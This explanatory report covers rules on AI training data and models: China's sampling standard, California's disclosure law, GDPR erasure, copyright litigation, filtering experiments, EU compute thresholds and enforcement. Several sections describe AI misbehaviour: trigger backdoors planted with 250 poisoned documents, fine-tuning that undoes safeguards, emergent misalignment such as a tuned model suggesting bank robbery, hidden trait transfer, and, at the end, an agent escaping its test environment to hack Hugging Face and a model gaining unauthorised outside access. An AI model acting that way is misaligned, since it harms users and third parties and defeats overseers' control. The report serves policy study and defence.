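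Repeating these tests is much easier than verifying an EU summary. Two inspectors with the same corpus and the same definition of "acceptable" should reach similar results. If the true failure rate is 4%, a random sample of 4,000 will usually come within about 0.6 percentage points of it. But the thresholds are loose. A corpus of a billion items could pass the human check with 40 million unacceptable ones. The check can keep out a source full of pornography, but it gives almost no assurance that a corpus is free of a few hundred documents on weapons. The machine check covers far more text, but it finds only what the keywords and classifiers recognise.

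The standard's 31 categories of risk include content that violates "core socialist values", alongside discrimination and infringement of people's rights. Even a precise pass rate therefore depends on value judgements, and a government with different values would have to write different categories. Inspectors can learn little about copyright or consent from sampling, so for those the standard relies on records such as licences, contracts and collection logs. Companies may run the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it, and the authorities can put the test questions to the model again without seeing any training data.

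### Disclosure laws in American states

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), it requires developers to post high-level summaries of the datasets they used. The statute lists twelve items for these summaries, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. It also covers companies that substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning. If the clinic were in California, the health-software firm might therefore have to publish a summary, even though its tuning is too light to make it the provider of a new model in the EU.

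*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* traces such laws partly to academics who advocated disclosures resembling nutrition labels, and warns that both are difficult to put into practice. Training data disclosures are harder to verify than food labels, because a laboratory can measure the sugar in a biscuit but can't test a chatbot to measure what share of its training data came from newspapers. AB 2013 doesn't give an agency the power to inspect the training data or set a penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices.

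xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that its datasets were trade secrets, so forced disclosure would take its property without compensation, and that the law compelled speech and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That decision was preliminary, and it concerned a law that asks only for high-level summaries. A state that demanded lists of individual works, or the exact mix of sources, would give a developer a stronger trade-secret argument.

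The disclosure requirements in New Mexico's HB 60 were written with older AI in mind. The bill's definition of AI covers systems that generate content, but as Wang and colleagues point out, it would require developers to disclose the "sources or owners of the datasets" and the "factors in the data" behind the outputs. A developer of software that predicts missed appointments could easily comply by naming the clinic that supplied the records and listing factors such as age, distance and past absences. The developer of a language model would have millions of sources, and no such list of factors exists for the answer "7.5 millilitres". That developer could comply only with a disclosure so general that the father would learn nothing from it.

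### Removing a person from a model

Privacy law raises a further difficulty because people may learn how their data is used, or change their minds about it, only after training. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. A company can find and delete a person's record in a database. A developer can also delete a person's data from a training corpus if it can identify which data is theirs, but the person may share a name with thousands of others.

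Removing a person's data from a trained model is harder than deleting it from a dataset. Training examples all adjust the same weights, so the model has no separate entry for a patient called Maria, although it may still repeat her address. The surest remedy is to delete her data and retrain the model from scratch. Researchers are developing faster methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust the weights to weaken the influence of particular data. But even if an inspector asks for the address in 500 ways and never gets it, a differently worded question might still produce it. A filter that blocks Maria's name gives her some protection but doesn't change the weights.

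Personal data is easier to erase from a model if it entered during tuning than during the original training. If the software firm used Maria's conversation with the clinic's assistant for tuning, it can delete the conversation, return to the original model and repeat the tuning in hours. The firm couldn't do this for a blog post in the developer's training corpus.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It rejected the argument that a model is always anonymous because it consists only of numbers. A model can count as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through ordinary questions, is insignificant, given all the means people are reasonably likely to use.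 The Board expects developers to support a claim of anonymity with documents, including the results of tests against known attacks.

The Opinion also said that a developer may be able to train on personal data without consent by relying on its "legitimate interest", if it needs the data to pursue that interest and people's rights don't outweigh it. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, write that training a general-purpose model on EU residents' personal data likely violated the GDPR. An authority that finds a violation can fine the developer or order it to erase some of the data. The Board said that if those measures aren't enough, the authority could order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model.

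Erasing a model would be a severe penalty and would disrupt every product built on it. The Board didn't make companies that deploy a model automatically responsible for the developer's breach, but said they should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer had trained it unlawfully. The clinic's software firm would struggle to make that assessment from a summary that leaves out the websites.

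### What a lawsuit found

In the United States, authors have enforced sourcing rules through the courts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, filed in 2024, three writers learned through pre-trial discovery that the company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It had also bought print books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that fair use, an exception in American copyright law, covered training the model on the writers' books and scanning purchased books, but not keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. Anthropic's liability therefore depended on how it had acquired the books, which company records showed but an expert could not have determined from the model.

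Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. The judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement covered far fewer works than the seven million pirated copies, partly because some copies were duplicates and partly because the class included only books with a timely US copyright registration. It did not require Anthropic to retrain or withdraw any model.

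The case shows that courts can obtain evidence about training data that developers don't volunteer, and can make breaking the rules expensive. AI Accountability Lab found in August 2026 that none of the data sources at issue in AI training lawsuits appeared in the EU summaries. But the litigation came years after the downloads and depended on features that many other claims lack. Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, without proof of actual loss, so hundreds of thousands of small claims together threatened the company. Someone whose old forum posts ended up in a corpus would have no comparable claim, and might never find out. The fair-use ruling also comes from a single trial court. Another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in a similar case that week, but suggested that authors with better evidence of market harm could often win.

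### Auditing the mix of data

Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, propose treating training data as a bank regulator treats investments. The company divides its data into categories and records the share of training examples it draws from each. These shares, written *w*, add up to 1. It trains a model on the mixture and measures two things. One is performance, M(*w*), for example how accurately the model predicts. The other is risk:

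σ(*w*) = αF(*w*) + βP(*w*) + γR(*w*)

F measures how unevenly the model performs for different groups. P measures defects in the data, such as missing consent or uncertain licences, and R measures how much performance changes when conditions shift. The regulator sets the weights for these three risks, α, β and γ, and caps the weighted total. It can also ban some categories and set minimum or maximum shares for others. Within these limits, the company chooses the mixture that performs best. It then publishes a general statement, files the exact shares with the regulator, and explains individual decisions to consumers by referring to the approved mixture.

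Yalta and Yalta illustrate this with a phone company that decides which customers may pay for a handset in instalments. Its data are 40% payment history, 25% tariff choices, 15% device details, 15% general usage and 5% detailed records of behaviour. They give the mixture a total risk of about 0.081, below a cap of 0.10, but their formula gives about 0.023 with the scores in their table. They also call a 10% limit on behavioural data binding, but a 5% share does not reach it. These are slips in an invented example, but the paper has no real one.

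A practical strength of the proposal is that an inspector could compare the filed figures with logs, since training software can record sampling shares automatically. A regulator would learn the mix of sources, which the EU template deliberately leaves out, without the company revealing it to competitors.

Several of its assumptions fit web-scale training badly. Payment history is a reasonably uniform category, while "web pages" includes novels, medical forums, pirated textbooks and propaganda. Splitting web pages into useful categories would mean sorting billions of documents by computer, which would introduce errors. The phone company also knows what its model is for and can measure performance on that task. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a data mixture that makes it better at programming may make it worse at Polish.

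Cost is another obstacle, since each candidate mixture needs its own training run. With only five categories, adjusted in steps of ten percentage points, there are 1,001 possible mixtures. Yalta and Yalta suggest using search methods that try far fewer mixtures and starting each run from a previous model. Developers could also experiment on small models, but they would have to show that the results carry over to large ones. Experiments on data poisoning suggest that a small number of planted documents can change how a model behaves. If so, a category's share of the data is a doubtful measure of its danger. Yalta and Yalta offer a version of the formula that gives more weight to rare, severe failures, but the regulator would still need a way to estimate those failures.

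The method looks more workable for tuning. The health-software firm has a few thousand sample conversations from sources it can name, and a single purpose. It could try a dozen mixtures in a week, measure how often each version's replies include a question about the syrup's strength, and keep the logs for an inspector.

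## How far does control of training data control a model's behaviour?

A rule on training data can make a model safer only if the data affect how the model behaves. Experiments since 2025 show that changing the data can change a model a great deal, especially by leaving it without some specialised knowledge. They also show that people often can't predict a model's behaviour from reading its data. The first result matters for laws that require developers to remove material, and the second for laws that require somebody to inspect what remains.

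### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model trained without text on biological threats would stay ignorant of them. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They used the full text for one model and filtered versions of it for the others.

To build the filter, the team had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. The strictest version deleted every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main corpus and 9% of a smaller set used at the end of training. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the suspect documents in that final set and kept the ones about ordinary biology, which reduced the deletions there to about 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much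 computing power as training.

The team measured knowledge with public multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless topics that overlap with weapons work. They had to prune the questions first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a format where the model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

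Then the team tried to put the knowledge back. Anyone can tune an open-weight model, and a few hundred steps of tuning or fewer had consistently undone earlier safeguards that developers add after training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than a tenfold improvement over those safeguards. Even harmless tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of them, "circuit breaking", which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. The same tuning did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

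Each tuning attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that good tuning data would be harder to get. The benchmark they used and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and producing data on real weapons would take rarer expertise.

These were weak models by commercial standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the standard questions, and never turned the models into chatbots. Making a weapon also takes much more than recalling facts about viruses. The result is still the best evidence that a developer can keep a body of knowledge out of a model, and that the knowledge stays out despite a fair amount of tampering.

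### What developers have found

Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training a model described only as medium-sized. Its score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss elsewhere. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's lead over chance, which was only 8.7 percentage points to begin with. The team did not test whether later tuning would restore the score.

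In the team's comparison of filters, a large model with written instructions was the best at recognising dangerous text in a set of artificial documents. But when the team added it as a second check on the real corpus, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the harmful questions. A regulator that approved filters for their accuracy on sample documents could therefore approve one that does nothing useful.

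Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show real dangerous abilities. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

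On medical exam questions the filtered models scored near chance, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The clinic's assistant couldn't run on such a model. Filtering out virology would cause a similar problem for a vaccine laboratory, although a developer could keep a separate version with the missing knowledge for approved users. Rathi and Radford found that a developer could train the knowledge back in fairly efficiently, but that doing so would still be expensive for an attacker.

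Nobody has publicly shown that these results hold for the largest models. The 2026 experiments on medicine used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that was trained on English documents but picked up some basic French from stray phrases. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still listed it as unknown whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

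*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which studies models that learn from protein sequences, reports that tuning could reverse the effects of filtering at relatively low cost. The researchers considered this hazardous enough to withhold their models, the filtered data and the tuning code. Protein models differ a lot from chatbots, so the result doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*, but a regulator can't assume that filtering is equally durable in every kind of model.

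Developers are adopting filtering anyway. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, among others, and identifies labelling data accurately at scale as the critical difficulty. OpenAI filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" out of the training data for one of its open-weight models, according to a company document quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Some developers do less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, explicit content and sensitive personal details, but leaves detection of specific harms to future work.

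Outsiders can't tell how well data filtering works. *Open Technical Problems* says that developers often omit how much data they filtered and how much computing power they used to do it. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about it. The EU's public summary covers how a developer removed illegal content, but hazardous science, such as a virology paper, can be legal, so a developer could complete that part without mentioning it.

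### How the missing knowledge comes back

Filtering training data limits what a model learns in training, but not what it can use from a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the abstract was included. Circuit breaking was a better safeguard in this case because it interferes with the model's use of the information, whether that comes from training or the prompt. The two methods complement each other, but no combination the team tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

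The weakness matters more now that many products can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous document, so can its user, and the model may add little. This holds for a simple lookup, but it is less reassuring if the model can combine 30 documents that the user could find but not understand.

A model may also work out something that appears in none of its training documents. People originally derived dangerous techniques from ordinary science, and a model trained on ordinary science has much of the same starting material. In the paracetamol case, suppose the developer deleted every page on children's doses from its corpus. A parent could still copy "15 milligrams per kilogram" from a leaflet, and the model would multiply that by the child's weight of 12 kilograms, because it learned multiplication from other pages, which the developer would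 also have to remove to prevent this.

How far this applies to real weapons is an open question. *Open Technical Problems* asks for experiments on whether, and at what scale, dangerous abilities arise from innocuous data. *Deep Ignorance* can't settle this because its models only responded to single questions. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help, because a model that has to reason its way to a dangerous answer writes out more of its thinking, giving a monitor more to detect. This only works if someone runs a monitor, which nobody can enforce on a downloaded copy of the model.

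### Why bad data can be useful

Removing harmful text from training data works less well when the aim is to make a model more polite or less willing to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered out toxic and other harmful text, then trained their models to be safe. Both teams found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick than the unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked one team's models by fine-tuning them, filtering gave no consistent protection.

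A model that has never seen a particular slur in training may fail to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data removes knowledge more effectively than propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so deleting those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Rudeness needs no special facts, because a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words. This hypothesis fits the results so far, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly judges filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

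Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that knows less about a subject is harder to train to refuse questions about it. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model whose training data had individual medical words removed learned this better than the one trained on unfiltered data, and refused about twice as many health questions. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

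Their explanation is that the first task only requires a model to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble getting it to answer questions about migraines while refusing those about pathogens.

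### A few hundred documents

An attacker can also add material to the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a "backdoor", a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The team trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and varied the number of poisoned documents.

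Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data made models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

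Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models safer. Rules like China's, which allow up to 4% of the items in a corpus to be unacceptable, rest on the same assumption. If the documents in the largest corpus averaged 1,000 tokens, roughly one in a million would be poisoned, too few for China's sampling test to catch. A search for gibberish would probably find these documents. But Souly and colleagues cite other work in which attackers taught a model a response that never appeared in the training text, so a filter had nothing obvious to catch.

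The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but added examples where it complied after a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and the team did not establish whether such backdoors survive commercial models' extensive post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The study therefore shows that very little data can change a model, but not that anyone could take over a commercial product this way.

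### Narrow tuning with broad effects

Tuning data is easier to inspect because there is less of it, but inspectors may still misjudge how it will affect the model. In 2025 Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

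Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and got the same effect from bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. One model, tuned on wrong answers about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Tuning on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and an inspector would find them harder to spot.

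Training data has a large but uneven effect on a model's behaviour. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. At those rates, 20 varied questions would very likely expose the problem, so testing the tuned model is much easier than predicting its behaviour from the tuning data. The choice of questions still matters, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that misalignment varies across questions. They could also partly predict this pattern from the model's internal activity before tuning. The tuning data alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome, and an inspector would also need to know something about the model being tuned.

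Emergent misalignment may draw on ordinary web text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified internal features that drive the effect in four open-weight models, then searched a million web documents for text that activates those features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. A developer can hardly remove every such story from the training data, and if O'Brien and colleagues are right about propensities, doing so might not help.

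There are two reasons not to exaggerate the danger. Most of the harmful datasets were artificial, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI saw broad misalignment from human-written data only when the model was already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. The damage was also easy to repair. Training on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. If the clinic's software firm tuned its assistant on conversations with subtly wrong doses, it could probably fix the model in an afternoon, provided it tested the model on more than doses.

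### Traits hidden in numbers

Training data can change a model's behaviour even when an inspector would find nothing objectionable in it. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference to another model through unrelated text, which they called subliminal learning. In one example, the researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

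Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested how robust subliminal learning is, mainly with the model Qwen2.5-7B. In one set of tests, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before tuning and 50.4% after tuning on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When the team removed the system prompt used during tuning, the figure dropped to 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small add-on.

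Nief and colleagues conclude that the channel is fragile, but the effect is strongest when a firm uses LoRA and keeps the same system prompt throughout, as a small firm might well do. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that the teacher and student must also share a base model. This is common when a firm uses a model to write training examples for its own copy. The same paper cites work in which backdoors spread this way, so the problem may extend beyond favourite animals. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, in tests with 30 colour preferences, a student could acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

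An inspector would learn a lot from a record of which model wrote the number lists and under what instructions, but nothing from reading the lists themselves. Developers already have to state in the EU template whether they trained on another model's output. For this risk, a more detailed answer would be more useful than access to the data.

### Should governance start with data?

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, uses some of this evidence to argue for governing the data before the model. In Singhal's view, a model's judgement comes from the people who wrote its data, ranked its answers, drafted its guiding principles and set the thresholds for its safety tests, so a developer that blames the model when it "goes rogue" overlooks them. Singhal therefore wants rules to set in advance what data developers may collect and train on, and for what purposes.

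Singhal's argument relies on the insecure-code experiment, where a narrow dataset overrode safeguards that OpenAI had trained into GPT-4o. It also relies on research showing that a small model can match a larger one if its data is specific enough, so a threshold based on the model alone may miss the small model. Singhal doesn't cite the filtering experiments, though *Deep Ignorance* is probably the strongest support for the proposal.

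The insecure-code result supports only half of the conclusion. It shows that data matter, but the researchers discovered the malicious behaviour by questioning the finished model. A rule against insecure code would have prevented that case. To prevent similar cases, officials would have to know beforehand which other narrow datasets have broad effects, and nobody predicted that car advice would. Singhal concedes that training can produce behaviour that none of the contributors anticipated, which is a good reason to test models as well.

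Singhal recognises that data are easy to copy and hard to police, and wants enforcement that doesn't rely on developers' own claims. Regulators would detect large training runs by the computing power they use. Statistical tests could then indicate whether a model had trained on a particular dataset, and publishers could plant markers in their text to reveal unauthorised use. National authorities would handle breaches through oversight and licensing. Singhal accepts that neither the tests nor the markers prove compliance.

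These tools suit large training runs much better than tuning. Training on 6,000 coding examples or 10,000 number lists takes so little computing power that no regulator would notice. The statistical tests also require a copy of the suspect dataset, which somebody who plants 250 documents won't hand over. A publisher's marker shows that a developer used the publisher's text, which helps in a copyright dispute but not in judging whether the model is dangerous.

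Limits on purpose are a further problem, since the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know most of its purposes. Singhal's case is persuasive for a short list of hazardous subjects, where the developer can filter before training and nobody can easily add the knowledge later. As a general order of priority it is weak, because several of the failures above came from data that looked harmless or were too few to find. Singhal calls model-level safeguards necessary and leaves their effectiveness as an empirical question. The effectiveness of data rules is one too, and the answer varies by harm:

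| Type of harm | Strength of data control | What a data rule could usefully require |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised dangerous knowledge, with no outside documents | Strong in models of up to about 7 billion weights; unproven in the largest | Filtering before training, with results from the finished model |
| The same knowledge when a user or search tool supplies it | Weak | Little, since the material arrives after training |
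| Malicious behaviour after narrow tuning | Partial | Expert checks of tuning examples, and broad tests after each run |
| Toxic language and willingness to assist with harm | Weak to partial | Keeping labelled bad examples so that the model can learn to recognise them |
| Backdoors and hidden traits | Weak by reading the data, partial by tracing their origin | Records of who or what produced each dataset |
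| Errors that depend on the situation | Weak | Accurate reference material, which reduces some errors |

The father's question about paracetamol belongs in the last row, because even a perfectly accurate corpus can't tell the model which bottle he has.

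## What can rules on the model itself achieve?

People often can't predict a model's behaviour from its training data, so several governments have written rules for the finished model. Each rule needs a trigger, which determines which models it covers, and a duty, which the developers of those models must carry out. The usual trigger is the amount of computing power used in training. A developer can calculate this before training starts, but it is only loosely related to danger. Duties such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents address the danger more directly but are much harder to check.

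### Counting training compute

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (another word for a weight) for each token of text. Running the text through the model accounts for two of them, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weight accounts for roughly four more. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the total compute, C, is:

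C ≈ 6 × N × D

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This model falls 10% short. Training it on two trillion more tokens, for a total of 17 trillion, would bring it to 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer would then have to notify the European Commission and take on much heavier duties, although the extra tokens would hardly change how dangerous the model is.

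Developers can also estimate training compute from hardware records. According to Mondaq's *Clarifying obligations under the AI Act*, the method in the Commission's draft guidelines combines the number of chips, the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity used. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example in which 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the chips in the example ran at about half their capacity. An inspector could check the hours against a cloud provider's bill.

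A lower threshold helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission uses 10²³ operations, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, but treats this only as a guide. PPC Land gives another example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² operations and so falls below the threshold. Officials could reasonably have chosen other numbers. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) shows that an earlier draft suggested 10²², which would have put the same model above the threshold.

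A developer can contest the 10²⁵ presumption by arguing that its model lacks the high-impact capabilities the Act is concerned with. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of business users. But designation requires an investigation, while the compute threshold applies automatically.

### Capability that the count misses

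A model can become more capable after training without much more training compute. One way is to let it do more work on each question, by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by trying a problem a hundred times and choosing the best attempt. This computation, called inference compute, takes about two operations per parameter for each token generated, so a 10,000-token answer from the 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Using more inference compute can greatly improve the answer, but it doesn't count towards the threshold because it isn't training.

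Tools have a similar effect. A model that can run code or search a database can do things the same weights couldn't do alone, and connecting the tool may involve no training.

Tuning uses training compute, but often very little. Tuning the example model on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks on filtered models, would take about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.002% of the original total. The EU counts the developer's own tuning before release, and California's law also counts the developer's later tuning, but tuning on this scale barely changes the total. Large runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can add much more. If a different company tunes the model, the original developer's total doesn't change, and the duties of the company that tunes it are a separate matter.

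*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much extra training compute would produce the same gains as such improvements. Most of the techniques it surveyed raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On a task where the gain is fivefold, the example model would perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but its legal count would stay at 9 × 10²⁴. The study reviewed published results and ran no new experiments, and the gains vary by task, so nobody can simply multiply a model's compute by five.

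Developers may also design around a compute threshold. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang and colleagues compare these thresholds with the EU's rules on genetically modified crops. Those rules targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers responded by using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, which could produce similar traits with comparable or greater risks. A developer slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP might likewise train on less text and use more inference compute to make up for the lost performance.

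Wang and colleagues expect compute thresholds to miss some harmful systems, such as a misinformation bot that may need little compute, and to cover some low-risk ones, such as a climate model that may need a lot. The EU partly avoids covering low-risk models because its rules also require a model to be general-purpose, but missing harmful ones is harder to avoid. A compute threshold is useful for choosing which models to examine first, as long as officials don't treat the models below it as safe.

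### What the EU asks of developers

Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act define when a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk and set out the notification procedure. Article 53 sets copyright and training-data duties for all general-purpose models and requires documentation for regulators and downstream developers. Article 54 requires non-EU developers to appoint a representative in the EU, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk.

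These articles are short, and most of the detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code make commitments in four main areas, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

**Documentation.** The developer fills in a standard form with details such as the model's architecture, size, training method, intended uses and energy consumption. It keeps the form for ten years and normally gives downstream developers the information they need within 14 days of a request. The health-software firm could therefore ask which uses the developer had approved, but it wouldn't learn from the form how often the model confuses two strengths of paracetamol.

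**Risk evaluation.** The developer must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for other systemic risks. It then writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

Before releasing a model, the developer compares the test results with risk levels it defined in advance, and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin, partly because tests may not bring out everything a model can do. A model that fails a task in a test may succeed with a better prompt or a new tool. The developer sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision, including five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for the developer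 to show only flattering examples, but the developer still designs many of the tests and sets the limits it has to meet.

**Incident reporting.** The developer must send its first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. If a child went to hospital after the clinic's assistant gave the wrong dose, the developer might have to report it, provided its model was in the systemic-risk tier. But it would first have to hear about the case, probably from the firm or the clinic.

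**Security.** The developer decides which kinds of attackers it must keep out, and protects the weights accordingly until it publishes or deletes them. This commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The Code addresses some of the capability that the compute count misses. A developer must update its report if further tuning, new tools or more inference compute materially changes what the model can do. If the change is deliberate, the developer must update the report before making the change available to customers. It also generally updates the reports on its most capable models every six months. But these requirements apply only to models that already meet the trigger, so the 100-billion-parameter model could gain the same tools without its developer having to write a report.

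The Code's legal status is weaker than its detail suggests. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. Developers that don't sign the Code must still meet Article 55 by other means that the Commission finds adequate, but they aren't bound by the 14 days or the five samples.

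### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can fine a company merely for refusing an information request, wherever the company is headquartered. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

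The Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Access to models has also been slow, judging by Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Mätzler reports that the Office's August information requests included extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

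Two incidents over the summer gave the Office its first difficult cases. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that acts through tools with little human direction, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

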